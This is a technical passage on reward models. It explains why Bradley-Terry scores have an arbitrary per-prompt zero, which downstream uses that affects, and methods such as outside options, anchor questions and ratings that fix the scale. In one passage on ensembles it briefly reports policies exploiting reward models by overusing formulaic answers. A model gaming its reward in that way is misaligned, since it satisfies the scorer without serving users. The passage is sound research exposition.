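Part of the drop might have occurred even with an excellent reward model. Responses that divide people tend to have average ratings near the middle of the scale, and correlations fall when there is less variation to predict. The averages are also less precise. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the average of 25 has a standard error of 0.28, which could easily change the order of responses with similar averages. The most contested groups were small too, ranging from 15 responses (the top 2%) to 120 (the top 16%).

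The study therefore gives good reason to distrust small score differences on open-ended prompts, but it does not show that reward models fail there because they follow Borda count. The researchers used average ratings as the standard, and a model that reproduced the Borda ranking perfectly could still rank responses differently from those ratings. With 25 comparisons of every pair in a small set of responses, researchers could calculate both rankings and see which one reward models follow more closely.

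## Does the absolute value of a score mean anything?

A Bradley-Terry model learns only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Those comparisons can't justify treating its scores as absolute measurements, but developers often do. For example, they throw out training examples that score below a cutoff, or conclude that a language model writes better poems than code because its poems score higher on average.

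### Why comparisons cannot fix a zero

Take any reward model and add a constant c(x) to its scores for every response to prompt x. The constant can be different for each prompt. The gap between responses A and B is then

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Adding a constant c(x) to the score of every response to a prompt x doesn't change the gaps between scores, and the Bradley-Terry model's predictions depend only on those gaps. The old and new scores therefore predict every comparison equally well and have the same training loss, so no amount of comparison data can distinguish them. Choices from larger sets and full rankings don't help either, because the constant multiplies every exponentiated score by exp(c(x)), which cancels in the softmax.

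Suppose three explanations of photosynthesis score 2, 1 and 0, and three limericks score 12, 11 and 10. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 for the limericks would fit the comparisons equally well. So we can't tell from the comparisons whether the best limerick is better than the best explanation, or whether any of the six responses is good.

A reward model's score gives a probability only when it is compared with another score. Applying the logistic function to a score of 2 gives 0.88, which is the probability that the response is preferred to a response to the same prompt that scores 0. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, describes the output as a probability that a response is "of high quality", but the data don't determine how good a response that scores 0 is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single Bradley-Terry score has "no intrinsic probabilistic meaning".

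Sun and colleagues raise the possibility of comparing responses to different prompts. With enough such comparisons, only one arbitrary constant would remain for the whole dataset, instead of one per prompt.

### Where a trained network's levels come from

A trained network still outputs a particular number for each response. For each labelled pair, training pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected response's score down by equal amounts, so the pushes cancel for any parameter that adds the same amount to both scores, such as a constant in the last layer. That parameter keeps its initial value unless the developer uses regularisation that shrinks it towards zero.

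The network also uses the same weights for every prompt, which can make the absolute values of its scores informative. If it learns from some prompts that factual errors lower a score, it will probably give low scores to all the responses to another prompt when they all contain errors. The absolute scores would then track quality, even though no annotator compared responses across prompts.

Shared weights can also produce meaningless score differences between prompts. Each label compares two responses to the same prompt, so the labels never directly correct an effect that the prompt's length or topic has on both scores. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) reports signs of this in a dataset whose prompts were split by length. All 17 reward models tested scored responses to the longer half lower on average, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, although people rated the responses in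 the two halves about equally helpful.

Score levels are at least regular enough to predict. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from each of five language models, and averaged the reward scores for each prompt and language model. They then trained a linear model to predict the average from an embedding of the prompt alone. For one reward model, the linear model explained between 46% and 59% of the variation on new prompts, depending on which language model wrote the responses. Within mathematics prompts, it explained only 19% to 34%.

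Hasanaliyev and colleagues offer two reasons, which they call speculation. Reward models are trained on many prompts with few responses each, which may lead them to score all prompts on a single scale. Some responses, such as refusals, may also get low scores whatever the prompt. Either way, score levels can be predictable without reflecting quality. For example, they would be predictable if a reward model took a point off every response to a long prompt.

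### What the size of a gap means

The scale of the scores is less arbitrary than their level, because doubling every score would change a predicted probability of 0.73 to 0.88, and the data can show which scale fits better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two responses' scores is the log-odds that the higher-scoring one is preferred. A gap of 1 therefore means odds of about 2.7 to 1 on every prompt, even if score levels are not comparable across prompts. This interpretation depends on the model's assumption about random errors.

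Even a correct gap between two scores measures how reliably people choose one response over the other, not how much better it is. Suppose two recipes are identical except for a spelling mistake in one, and 95% of annotators choose the one without it. The gap is 2.9. If one answer recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, but only 60% of annotators notice and choose the safe answer, the gap is just 0.41, even though the wrong choice could do far more harm.

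If all annotators choose response A over response B, the comparisons do not determine how large the gap between their scores should be. The loss keeps falling as A's lead grows, so the final gap depends on when the developer stops training and how strong the regularisation is. When each pair has only one label, as is usual, every pair looks unanimous unless similar pairs have conflicting labels.

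Scores can also rank responses in the right order but be too far apart or too close together. The Ties section of *RewardBench 2* (2025) checks for this among correct answers, which should all get similar scores.

#### Turning gaps into confidence

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested in *WILDREWARD* whether larger score gaps mean more reliable verdicts. They trained their reward model, WildReward, on 186,000 chatbot responses. Another language model labelled each one with one of four levels of user satisfaction, which it inferred mainly from the user's next message. WildReward's score is the expected level, from 1 for outright rejection to 4 for explicit satisfaction.

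A gap on this scale isn't a log-odds, so Peng and colleagues fitted a formula to convert it into a confidence:

confidence = σ(a × gap + b)

The researchers chose a and b using half the pairs from a benchmark and tested the result on the other half. WildReward's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 2.8 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for ArmoRM. When they kept only pairs with a gap above 0.2, about half the total, accuracy rose to 87%.

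The gap between WildReward's scores for two responses is therefore a useful guide to when it is likely to have picked the right one. The test doesn't show whether the gap predicts how many people would choose each response, because every benchmark pair has one correct answer. It also doesn't isolate the effect of Bradley-Terry training, because ArmoRM learned from ratings too. And since the test uses only gaps, it can't show whether a score of 3 means the same thing on two different prompts.

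### Which uses depend on the level

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski list common uses of reward scores and whether a constant added to one prompt's scores would affect them. This table extends their list to reinforcement learning, ensembles and changes of scale:

| Use | Add a constant to one prompt's scores | Double every score |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | no effect | no effect |
| Best policy under a KL penalty | no effect | same as halving β |
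| Scores standardised within each prompt | no effect | no effect |
| Difference between two policies' averages on the same prompts | no effect | doubles |
| Difference between averages on different prompts | can reverse | doubles |
| Keeping the top 30% of responses across prompts | can change which stay | no effect |
| Accepting responses above a fixed cutoff | can change which pass | can change which pass |
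| Minimum over several reward models | can change the choice if only one model shifts | can change the choice if only one model's scores double |

The constant drops out of the best policy under a KL penalty because

exp((r + c) / β) = exp(r / β) × exp(c / β)

The second factor is the same for every response, so the normalising constant Z(x) absorbs it.

The level can still slow training. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each update raises the probability of a sampled response in proportion to its score. With scores of 102, 101 and 100, training pushes all three responses up almost equally, and their small differences emerge only after many samples. Developers therefore subtract a baseline from each score. GRPO subtracts the average score of the responses to the same prompt and usually divides by their standard deviation. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 then become 1.22, 0 and −1.22,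 the same as scores of 2, 1 and 0 would.

Scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 also become 1.22, 0 and −1.22. This prevents slow training when the gaps are tiny, but it gives trivial differences between responses the same weight as large ones.

Model routing, which sends each prompt to one of several language models, can work even if the absolute level of the scores has no meaning. Hasanaliyev and colleagues predict the average reward each model would earn on a prompt, subtract a charge for computing cost and choose the model with the highest result. A constant added to every score for a prompt doesn't change that choice, although the scale of the scores affects how much quality the router will give up to save money. The absolute level does matter when a system tries a cheap model first and calls a larger one only if the answer isn't good enough.

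*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends an extra calibration step to convert scores into probabilities for routing and safety checks. But a single conversion formula for all prompts cannot correct constants that vary between prompts. If a score of 2 means a good answer on one prompt and a poor one on another, the formula still gives both answers the same probability.

#### Transforming the scores

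Any nonlinear transformation of the scores can make their absolute level matter, even for a single prompt. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) uses log σ(r) so that improving a poor response counts for more than improving a good one. If A and B score 2 and 1, their transformed scores are 0.19 apart. If we subtract an arbitrary constant of 5 from both original scores, giving −3 and −4, the transformed scores are 0.97 apart.

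If β is 1 and the reference model writes A and B equally often, the best policy would write A 1.2 times as often as B in the first case and 2.6 times as often in the second. The paper avoids this difference by first subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt, which removes the constant.

### When several reward models vote

Developers sometimes combine several reward models so that a policy can't profit from one model's mistakes. A cautious way to do this is to give each response the lowest score that any of the models gives it. Suppose two models score responses A and B as follows:

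| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 1 | 2 |
| Second model | 3 | 0 |
| Minimum | 1 | 0 |

The minimum picks A. Now subtract 5 from both of the first model's scores, which doesn't change any comparison it predicts:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| First model, shifted | −4 | −3 |
| Second model | 3 | 0 |
| Minimum | −4 | −3 |

The minimum now picks B, because the first model's scores are always lower and the second model no longer has any influence. Averaging the two models' scores would pick A before and after the shift, because the shift lowers both responses' averages by 2.5.

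Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, conclude that minimums and medians are "meaningless" if reward models settle on different constants. Their remedy is to add a small penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

η × [r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected)]²

Here η is a small positive number. The penalty pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite values, such as 0.5 and −0.5, so scores from different models end up at similar levels. This makes them comparable but gives them no absolute meaning, since the scores average about zero for both a pair of excellent answers and a pair of terrible ones.

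Matching the levels also doesn't correct errors that the models share. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward models but did not eliminate it. For example, policies trained for helpfulness still overused formulaic answers, because all the reward models favoured them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as developers average more unbiased reward models, the true reward of the resulting policy approaches the best possible, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models. If the models share a bias, the policy instead converges on what is best according to the biased average.

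### The case for using only the order

Since the level of a score is arbitrary and the gaps between scores depend on assumptions about error, a developer might prefer to keep only the order. Sun and colleagues argue that the order is enough for picking good responses. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to reinforcement learning. It replaces each response's score with the share of the reference model's responses that score lower, counting ties as half.

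A response's score can be replaced by the share of the reference model's responses that it beats, counting ties as half. If the reference model writes A, B and C equally often, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.83, 0.5 and 0.17. Scores of 50, 3 and −1 become the same shares, because only the order of the scores matters. Balashankar and colleagues estimated these shares from 100 sampled responses per prompt. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, policies trained on the shares achieved higher win rates than policies trained with rival methods, for the same departure from the reference model. On summarisation, they did about as well. A larger reward model judged the responses, so the results show only that discarding the size of the gaps between scores did no harm by that model's standard.

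Balashankar and colleagues also report that ordinary reward models are "typically miscalibrated". They scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts and compared the scores with the responses' ranks. On most prompts, the scores were far from proportional to the ranks, and the size of the discrepancy varied between prompts.

The paper's definition of calibration requires scores to be evenly spread over the reference model's responses, so a Bradley-Terry model that predicted every human choice perfectly would still fail the test on any prompt where most responses were about equally good. The experiment does show that the same score gap can mean a large difference in rank on one prompt and a small one on another.

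Ranks are a poor measure of absolute quality because the best of 100 terrible answers gets almost the same value as the best of 100 excellent ones. This is harmless when the policy has to answer every prompt, but it makes ranks useless to a developer who wants to know which answers to discard.

### Comparing language models by their average scores

Averages over the same prompts are a fairly safe use of raw scores, because every language model's average includes the same constants. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used five reward models to score many language models' responses to 805 prompts, then compared the average scores with Chatbot Arena's Elo ratings, which are Bradley-Terry scores on a different scale. The two correlated strongly, but some language models' average scores were much too high, most clearly those of a version of Gemma 2 9B that had been through preference training.

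Arbitrary constants cannot explain this, because all the language models answered the same prompts. The reward models were evidently wrong about the comparisons themselves. Zhu and colleagues measure the error by comparing the win rate implied by the reward scores with the one implied by the Elo ratings:

mismatch = |reward win rate − Elo win rate| / max(Elo win rate, 1 − Elo win rate)

If two language models have equal Elo ratings but the reward scores imply that one wins 80% of the time, the mismatch is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. Zhu and colleagues then add a constant to the overrated model's scores so that the win rate they imply matches the one implied by the Elo ratings. They use the corrected scores to relabel pairs of responses to 20,000 prompts and train the reward model further on the new labels.

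Average accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark rose from 69.9% to 71.5% for a Skywork reward model with a mismatch of 0.64. Training on the uncorrected labels raised its accuracy only to 70.0%. For a reward model with a mismatch of 0.16, accuracy fell slightly, from 66.3% to 66.0%.

The correction is crude, however, because one constant can't suit every kind of prompt. The Skywork model's mismatch ranged from 0.32 on mathematics and reasoning to 0.89 on factual questions. The correction can also overcorrect. Emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in chosen responses as in rejected ones under the original labels, but only 0.6 times as often under the corrected labels.

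The method also depends on the scale of the scores. If people prefer one language model 60% of the time on every prompt, and the reward model's score gaps are three times too large, its scores will imply a win rate of 77%. This would count as favouritism under Zhu and colleagues' measure, although the reward model is only overconfident.

### Do raw scores track quality across prompts?

The best argument for treating reward scores as measurements is that they work better as measurements than the mathematics guarantees. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on 378 HelpSteer prompts, each with four responses that annotators had rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. They pooled all 1,512 responses, kept the 30% with the highest reward scores and averaged the human ratings of those.

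Random selection would average 2.83, and selecting by the human ratings themselves would average 3.73. Three reward models trained on comparisons reached 3.20 to 3.27, and three trained on ratings reached 3.28 to 3.33. The second group had an advantage because the training data for two of its models included HelpSteer ratings.

To find out how much the levels contributed, the researchers sampled 12 new responses to each prompt from two small language models and subtracted the new responses' average score from the score of each original response. This preserves the order within each prompt but removes most of the differences in level between prompts. Selection got worse for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, whereas it should have improved if those differences were mostly arbitrary. Skywork-Reward-V2, which had been trained on comparisons, dropped the most and lost about three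 quarters of its advantage over random selection.

On a test of instruction following, where a program checks whether each response obeys the prompt, the same adjustment lowered the share of selected responses that passed by 6 to 11 percentage points. On news summaries, the losses were smaller, and one model's result barely changed. Together, these results are strong evidence that the levels contain information about quality, even in reward models whose training did not guarantee it.

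Reward models' scores also depend on the prompt much more than people's ratings do. In HelpSteer2, a later dataset, the average human rating hardly varied between prompts beyond what chance would produce, but differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six reward models' scores.

Accuracy within prompts does not reliably show how good the absolute scores are, either. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained two otherwise identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on HelpSteer ratings, one to match each prompt's average rating and one to match only the differences within prompts. The second was slightly better at ordering responses to the same prompt (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses it selected across prompts had a lower average rating (3.23 against 3.35).

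WildReward should have an advantage here, because its training labels have the same meaning on every prompt. Peng and colleagues tested it on 948 responses, each labelled as well or badly received by the user. They measured how often a well-received response outscored a badly received one from a different conversation, and WildReward did significantly better than several conventional reward models. But the test labels came from the same source as its training data, through nearly the same labelling process. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested WildReward on HelpSteer, the responses it selected averaged 3.24, no better than those selected by conventional reward models.

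It is also unclear whether better selection leads to better language models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered a training set twice, once by raw scores and once by scores with the prompt averages removed. The two filters kept very different examples, but a small language model trained on either set won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with the original.

A fixed score cutoff is riskier than selecting a top fraction of responses. A cutoff set to keep 30% of the responses to half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26% to 35% on the other half. On HelpSteer2, the same cutoff kept 46% to 60% for five of the six reward models. Some of that increase may reflect better responses, because the two datasets' responses came from different sources, but a developer can't tell how much from the scores alone.

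## Ways to give scores a fixed zero and scale

Ordinary comparisons leave an arbitrary constant in the scores for every prompt, so a developer who wants to know whether an answer is good enough has to collect something else. There are five main options:

| Extra data | What a score of zero means | What fixes the scale |
|---|---|---|
| An option to reject every response | people accept and reject the response equally often | log-odds of acceptance |
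| Two yes-or-no questions about each response | a point set by the two thresholds | the distance between the thresholds |
| Comparisons between responses to different prompts | nothing, but all prompts share one constant | log-odds of a preference |
| Strength of preference | nothing, and each prompt keeps its own constant | relative sizes of the gaps |
| Ratings | zero on the rating scale | the units of the rating scale |

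All five methods change what a score means, but the resulting models still read one response at a time, even if the annotators saw several together. A response's score therefore doesn't depend on the other candidates.

### Letting annotators reject every response

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, give annotators an outside option, which is to reject all the responses on offer. They treat rejection as one more item in the softmax, with a score C that depends on the prompt. If s is the usual score, including its arbitrary constant, people who see A and B choose A with probability

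P(A) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(C) + exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B)))

Now divide the top and bottom by exp(C) and write r for s − C:

P(A) = exp(r(A)) / (1 + exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The 1 in the denominator belongs to rejection, so people reject both responses with probability 1 divided by the same total. The ratio of the two probabilities is exp(r(A)), which gives

r(A) = log (P(A) / P(reject both))

The score is therefore the log-odds of choosing A over rejecting everything. If A is the only response offered, people accept it with probability σ(r(A)), so a score of 0 means half of them accept it.

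Rejections provide the information that comparisons lack. If A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, people reject all three 8% of the time. If the scores are −3, −4 and −5, people reject all three 93% of the time, although every comparison between two responses stays the same. The reward model learns r directly from the recorded choices, without estimating the rejection score separately.

#### Fewer false acceptances, or faster sampling

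Rho and Lee tested this on film reviews from IMDB, using a 270-million-parameter language model they had trained to write positive reviews. An existing sentiment classifier provided the true scores, from −1 for a negative review to 1 for a positive one, and any review scoring above 0 counted as acceptable. A simulated annotator added Gumbel noise to the scores of two reviews and to a score of 0 for rejecting both, then chose the option with the highest of the three results.

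A false acceptance happens when the reward model gives the winning response a positive score but its true score is negative. On hard prompts, best-of-N makes this more likely, because every extra sample is another chance for the reward model to overrate a bad response. If all the responses are bad and each has a 5% chance of getting a positive score, the chance of a false acceptance is 5% with one response and 81% with 32. In the experiment, false acceptances rose from 104 with one response per prompt to 210 with 32, even though the average true score improved.

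Rho and Lee's remedy is to generate the 32 responses in two batches of 16, and to stop after the first batch if its best score exceeds a cutoff. They chose the cutoff using responses to hard prompts, so that the best of N responses exceeds it only as often as a single response exceeds 0. This put the cutoff at 0.60 after 16 responses and 0.75 after 32. False acceptances fell by 70%, from 210 to 63. But the system also rejected 548 acceptable responses, up from 74, so the share of acceptable responses it accepted fell from 95% to 66%.

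The method's other main result, a 22% reduction in sampling time, came from a different setting, in which the cutoff stays at 0 and sampling stops as soon as a batch contains a response above it. The average time fell from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds. However, this setting produced 225 false acceptances, slightly more than ordinary best-of-32, so developers have to choose between the two benefits.

The 70% figure also doesn't measure the value of the outside option. The best-of-32 baseline used the same kind of reward model and accepted anything above 0, so the improvement came from a stricter cutoff. Rho and Lee did not compare their model with a Bradley-Terry model with a cutoff tuned on a few labelled examples. Such a model might have done well here, because the same standard of acceptability applied to every prompt.

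#### What moves the zero

Standards vary across real prompts, and Rho and Lee expect people to tolerate fewer errors in an answer to a factual question than in creative writing. A score of 1 then means the same odds of acceptance for both, but not the same quality. Such a score suits a developer who wants to pass a customer to a human agent when no answer is good enough. It is less useful for comparing the quality of a model's poems with that of its code, since a mediocre poem could outscore a good program.

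The zero can also depend on how many responses annotators see, because a softmax with an outside option still assumes IIA. If half of people would accept a response on its own, its score should be 0. If annotators see two near-copies of it, the softmax predicts that two thirds will accept one of them. But someone who rejects the first copy will probably reject the second too, so only half will accept one. To fit that result, the model must score each copy at −0.69. With four copies, the score falls to −1.39, even though people's opinions of the response haven't changed.

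Rho and Lee acknowledge the assumption and call it a tolerable approximation. Their simulation couldn't test it because the annotator's errors were independent by construction. One way to avoid the problem is to ask about a single response at a time. The outside option then becomes a yes-or-no question, with no other responses to influence the answer, but annotators no longer compare responses.

Developers can shift the zero by accident when they clean their data. Suppose annotators reject every response in 10% of cases, and a developer balances the dataset by repeating those cases until they make up half of it. Every score then falls by 2.2, according to a formula that Rho and Lee take from econometrics. A response that 80% of people would accept, with a true score of 1.39, ends up at −0.81 and looks unacceptable. Discarding the rejections is worse, because nothing is left to fix the zero.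 Nvidia did this with *HelpSteer2-Preference*, whose annotators could mark "Neither response is valid".

### Two questions about each response

When a model predicts a mean and a spread for each response, comparisons fix neither the zero nor the unit of its scores. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that two extra questions about each response are enough to fix both. The questions are whether the response reaches a low threshold, τ₁, and whether it reaches a high one, τ₂. A developer might describe the thresholds to annotators as "at least passable" and "good".

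Suppose that people's scores for a response follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the shares of people who say yes to the two questions are q₁ and q₂. Look up the point on a standard bell curve that corresponds to each share, so that 84% becomes 1, 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes −1, and call these points z₁ and z₂. Then:

μ − τ₁ = σ × z₁

μ − τ₂ = σ × z₂

Subtracting one equation from the other leaves only σ unknown:

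σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₁ + σ × z₁

Setting the threshold for "passable" at −1 and for "good" at 1 fixes the zero and scale. If 84% of people find a response at least passable and 16% find it good, its score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. The calculation uses only answers about the response itself, so no prompt-specific constant can enter the score.

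The proof assumes a bell curve, and the answers to two questions aren't enough to test that assumption. The assumption fails for the responses people disagree about most sharply. If half of readers love a political joke and half hate it, the same 50% will call it both passable and good. Both z values are then 0, and the formula divides by zero. A third question would at least reveal the problem.

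In their experiments, Fang and colleagues derived the answers from model scores instead of asking people. They scored each response with either a Skywork reward model or one of two DeepSeek models acting as a judge, subtracted the average score over the training set, and placed the thresholds at matching points in the upper and lower parts of the range. A score of 0 therefore means something like "average for this dataset" rather than "good enough". Each response had one fixed answer to each question, so any information about disagreement between people had to come from the comparisons, which several annotators had labelled.

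The extra labels still made the reward models more accurate. With Llama 3.2 3B and the MultiPref dataset, the anchored models got between 78.4% and 82.1% of RewardBench pairs right. A Gaussian model without anchors got 73.2%, and Bradley-Terry models got 71.7% when trained on vote shares and 75.9% when trained on majority votes. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the model with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2%, while the Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares scored 59.3%. Using half of the anchor labels hardly reduced the gains on RewardBench.

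It's unclear how much of this improvement came from fixing the zero and scale, because the anchored models learned from a strong judge's labels for every response and the models they beat did not. A Bradley-Terry model that also learned from those labels would have been a fairer comparison. The evidence that the anchors changed what the model learned about spread is more direct. Adding them weakened a strong correlation between the predicted means and standard deviations. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from each mean also improved best-of-N selection, as judged by a larger reward model.

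### Comparing responses to different prompts

The explanations of photosynthesis score 2, 1 and 0, and the limericks score 12, 11 and 10. If people judge the best explanation to be a better answer than the worst limerick 73% of the time, the explanation must score one point more than that limerick, so the limericks' scores become 3, 2 and 1. Enough comparisons between answers to different prompts would put every prompt on one scale. That scale would still have no fixed zero, because adding the same number to every score leaves the differences unchanged. A developer could therefore say that one answer is better than another, but not that either is good.

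Sun and colleagues propose such comparisons for another reason: they should produce more accurate labels. Two responses to the same prompt are often about equally good, and annotators make more mistakes when the difference is small. In one of their examples, the scores for each prompt follow a bell curve, and annotators at a given skill level label 67.5% of pairs correctly. That rises to 77.8% if the scores are twice as spread out. Pairing responses to different prompts tends to widen the differences, because some prompts get better answers than others. Sun and colleagues prove that this pairing improves the average accuracy of the labels if the scores for every prompt follow a symmetrical, single-peaked curve of the same shape and annotators' accuracy rises smoothly with the gap, at a diminishing rate.

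They then trained reward models on 40,000 labels of each kind, with an existing reward model as the annotator. Comparisons across prompts gave better results with responses from six language models on both of Anthropic's datasets. To find out why, they scored ten responses per prompt and built one training set from the two middle responses and another from the best and the worst. Training on the middle pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model. Comparing across prompts helped a great deal with those pairs but made little difference with the best and worst responses. Randomly chosen pairs had score gaps nearly as small as those of the middle pairs, so ordinary preference data may well have the same problem.

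Sun and colleagues judged their reward models by best-of-500 selection, which is unaffected by adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores. The results therefore show only that the labels were more informative, and don't test whether the level of the scores became meaningful.

The simulated annotator also had an easier task than a person would, because it only had to compare the scores a reward model gave to, for example, a limerick and an explanation of photosynthesis. A person would have to judge how well each response answers its own prompt, and someone who loves limericks might pick the limerick for that reason alone. The theory assumes that wider gaps between scores are easier to judge, which is plausible for two answers to the same question but much less so for a proof and a poem.

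### Recording how strong a preference is

Another option is to use the grades of preference that developers usually discard. Liu, Pan and colleagues note in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) that Meta collected four grades of preference for Llama 3, then merged the top two and discarded every comparison with a lower grade.

Their alternative is to turn each grade into a share of the population. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. If z is the share that a label stands for, the loss is

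loss = −z × log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − z) × log σ(r(B) − r(A))

The loss is lowest when σ(r(A) − r(B)) equals z. A label of "slightly better" pulls the gap between the scores towards log 3, or 1.10, and a tie pulls it towards 0. Ordinary labels set z to 1 or 0, so a single label always pushes the preferred response's score further above the other's. Graded labels help to fix the scale, but they don't fix the zero, because the loss still depends only on differences between scores. If every label is a tie, a reward model can fit the data perfectly by giving all responses the same score. Models that Liu and colleagues trained only on ties did no better than chance.

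The method assumes that labels are right on average. If 80% of people prefer A, then 60% of annotators might answer "better" and 40% "the same", which averages 0.8 when "better" counts as 1 and "the same" as 0.5. In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues generated labels that met this condition, taking the true shares from a large reward model. A model built on Llama 3.2 1B got 76.7% of RewardBench pairs right after training on two-way labels, 80.2% with three grades and 81.0% with five. Training on the exact shares gave 81.9%.

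Real annotators may use the labels differently. With the two recipes that differ only in a spelling mistake, the 95% of annotators who choose the correct one would probably call it only "slightly better", a label that stands for 75%. The suggested instructions would help only if annotators could set aside how strongly they feel and estimate how many people would agree with them.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, make the weaker assumption that signs of preference strength put comparisons in roughly the right order. Suppose one annotator chose A over B in 1.2 seconds and D over E in 2.3 seconds. Quick choices tend to reflect strong preferences, so training encourages the score gap between A and B to be larger than the gap between D and E. It does this with a Plackett-Luce ranking of gaps instead of responses. The last item in each ranking is a fixed gap of 0, representing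 no preference, so training also pushes the other gaps above 0. With only one comparison in the ranking, the loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

The method can rank each annotator's comparisons separately, so it doesn't matter if some people read faster than others or say "much better" more freely. But the 0 in the ranking means a zero gap between two scores, not a zero score. Even perfect information about preference strength would only show how large the gaps are relative to each other. The zero point of the scores would still be a convention, as it is for temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Since every comparison involves a single prompt, a different constant could also be added to the scores for each prompt without changing any comparison.

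Kaufmann and colleagues tested three signals of preference strength on MultiPref, in which four people judged each pair. Ranking comparisons by how far the four agreed raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over Bradley-Terry, and matched Bradley-Terry's result with about 30% fewer pairs. Annotators' stated preference strength added only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Response times did not help, perhaps because annotators also had to give reasons and fill in other ratings. Agreement is the most expensive of the three signals because it requires several annotators per pair, and it measures how widely people share a preference rather than how much better the response is.

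### Rating responses directly

Ratings are the simplest way to fix a zero. If annotators score each response from 0 to 4 and a model learns to predict the result, a prediction of 3 means "mostly helpful" on any prompt. But annotators may use the scale differently. One annotator's 3 may be another's 4, and an annotator may become stricter after reading a run of excellent answers. If a developer assigns annotators to prompts at random, these differences average out over a large dataset. But if strict experts rate all the medical answers and lenient volunteers rate all the poems, the model will learn to score medical answers lower.

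Comparisons avoid this problem, because a strict annotator marks both responses down. But they are not necessarily more reliable. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators agreed only moderately about which response was better and by how much, scoring 0.49 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Nvidia raised agreement to 0.88 by keeping the three most similar judgements of each pair, then dropping pairs on which the judgements still varied widely or averaged near zero. Agreement on the helpfulness ratings was 0.79.

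#### Ratings against comparisons

In 2024, that dataset allowed the first well-matched test of the two kinds of label. The annotators rated both responses and then compared them, so Nvidia could train 70-billion-parameter models on either ratings or comparisons of the same text. On RewardBench, the rating model scored 93.0% and the best Bradley-Terry model, trained on comparisons, scored 92.7%. Its training gave more weight to strong preferences, and without that weighting the score was 91.5%.

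Training on ratings first and then on weighted comparisons gave 93.7%, so each kind of label evidently contained information that the other lacked. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, for example, annotators still consistently preferred one response. Nvidia reached 94.1%, the top score on RewardBench at the time, by extrapolating the change in the network's weights from the first stage to the second.

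RewardBench compares responses to the same prompt, so these results don't measure the level of the scores. The rating models' scores mostly stayed between 0 and 4, while the final model's ranged from −33.5 to 2.65. The final model had started out as a rating model, so the second stage of training and the extrapolation removed the fixed scale it had learned in the first stage. *HelpSteer2-Preference* therefore recommends rating models for filtering data by a cutoff, and Bradley-Terry models for reinforcement learning.

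*Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also favours ratings for reinforcement learning. The developers trained two reward models for an image generator from the same kind of base model. One was trained on people's scores between 1 and 5, and the other on their choices between two images, using the Bradley-Terry loss. Both scored a single image at a time. The generator trained with the rating model produced images with finer textures and fewer flaws, and the developers used ratings for all their later reward models of this type. They argue that a rating shows how good an image is, which a choice between two images does not.

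The evidence for this is a set of example images, with no measured win rate. The two datasets also differed in their prompts and judging criteria, as well as in the form of their labels. The rated images came from prompts based on portrait photographs, and annotators scored them for visual quality and realism. In the paired data, annotators had to prioritise faithfulness to the prompt, then lack of distortions, then texture and beauty. A reward model that learned from ratings of texture would naturally lead to better textures.

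A fixed zero can't explain the result, because the training method was a version of GRPO, which is unaffected by adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt. If ratings did help, they must have put the responses in a better order or given better gaps between their scores.

#### Turning ratings into differences

Developers who have ratings can still train on differences between them, and *Pointwise or Pairwise* sets out when they should. It assumes that the average rating of a response is the sum of two parts, one that the model can learn from the response and one that depends only on the prompt:

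rating(x, y) = f(x, y) + b(x)

The second part, b(x), might come from a strict annotator. If that person takes a point off both responses to a prompt, ratings of 4 and 3 become 3 and 2, and the difference is still 1. Because b(x) cancels out of the differences, it doesn't affect a model trained on them, but a model trained on the ratings themselves has to account for it, which may distort the model's estimate of f.

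When the model must come from a finite list of candidate functions, the guarantee for training on raw ratings includes an error from b(x) that more data does not remove, while the guarantee for training on differences has no such term. The paper also constructs a case in which training on differences succeeds but training on raw ratings fails however much data there is.

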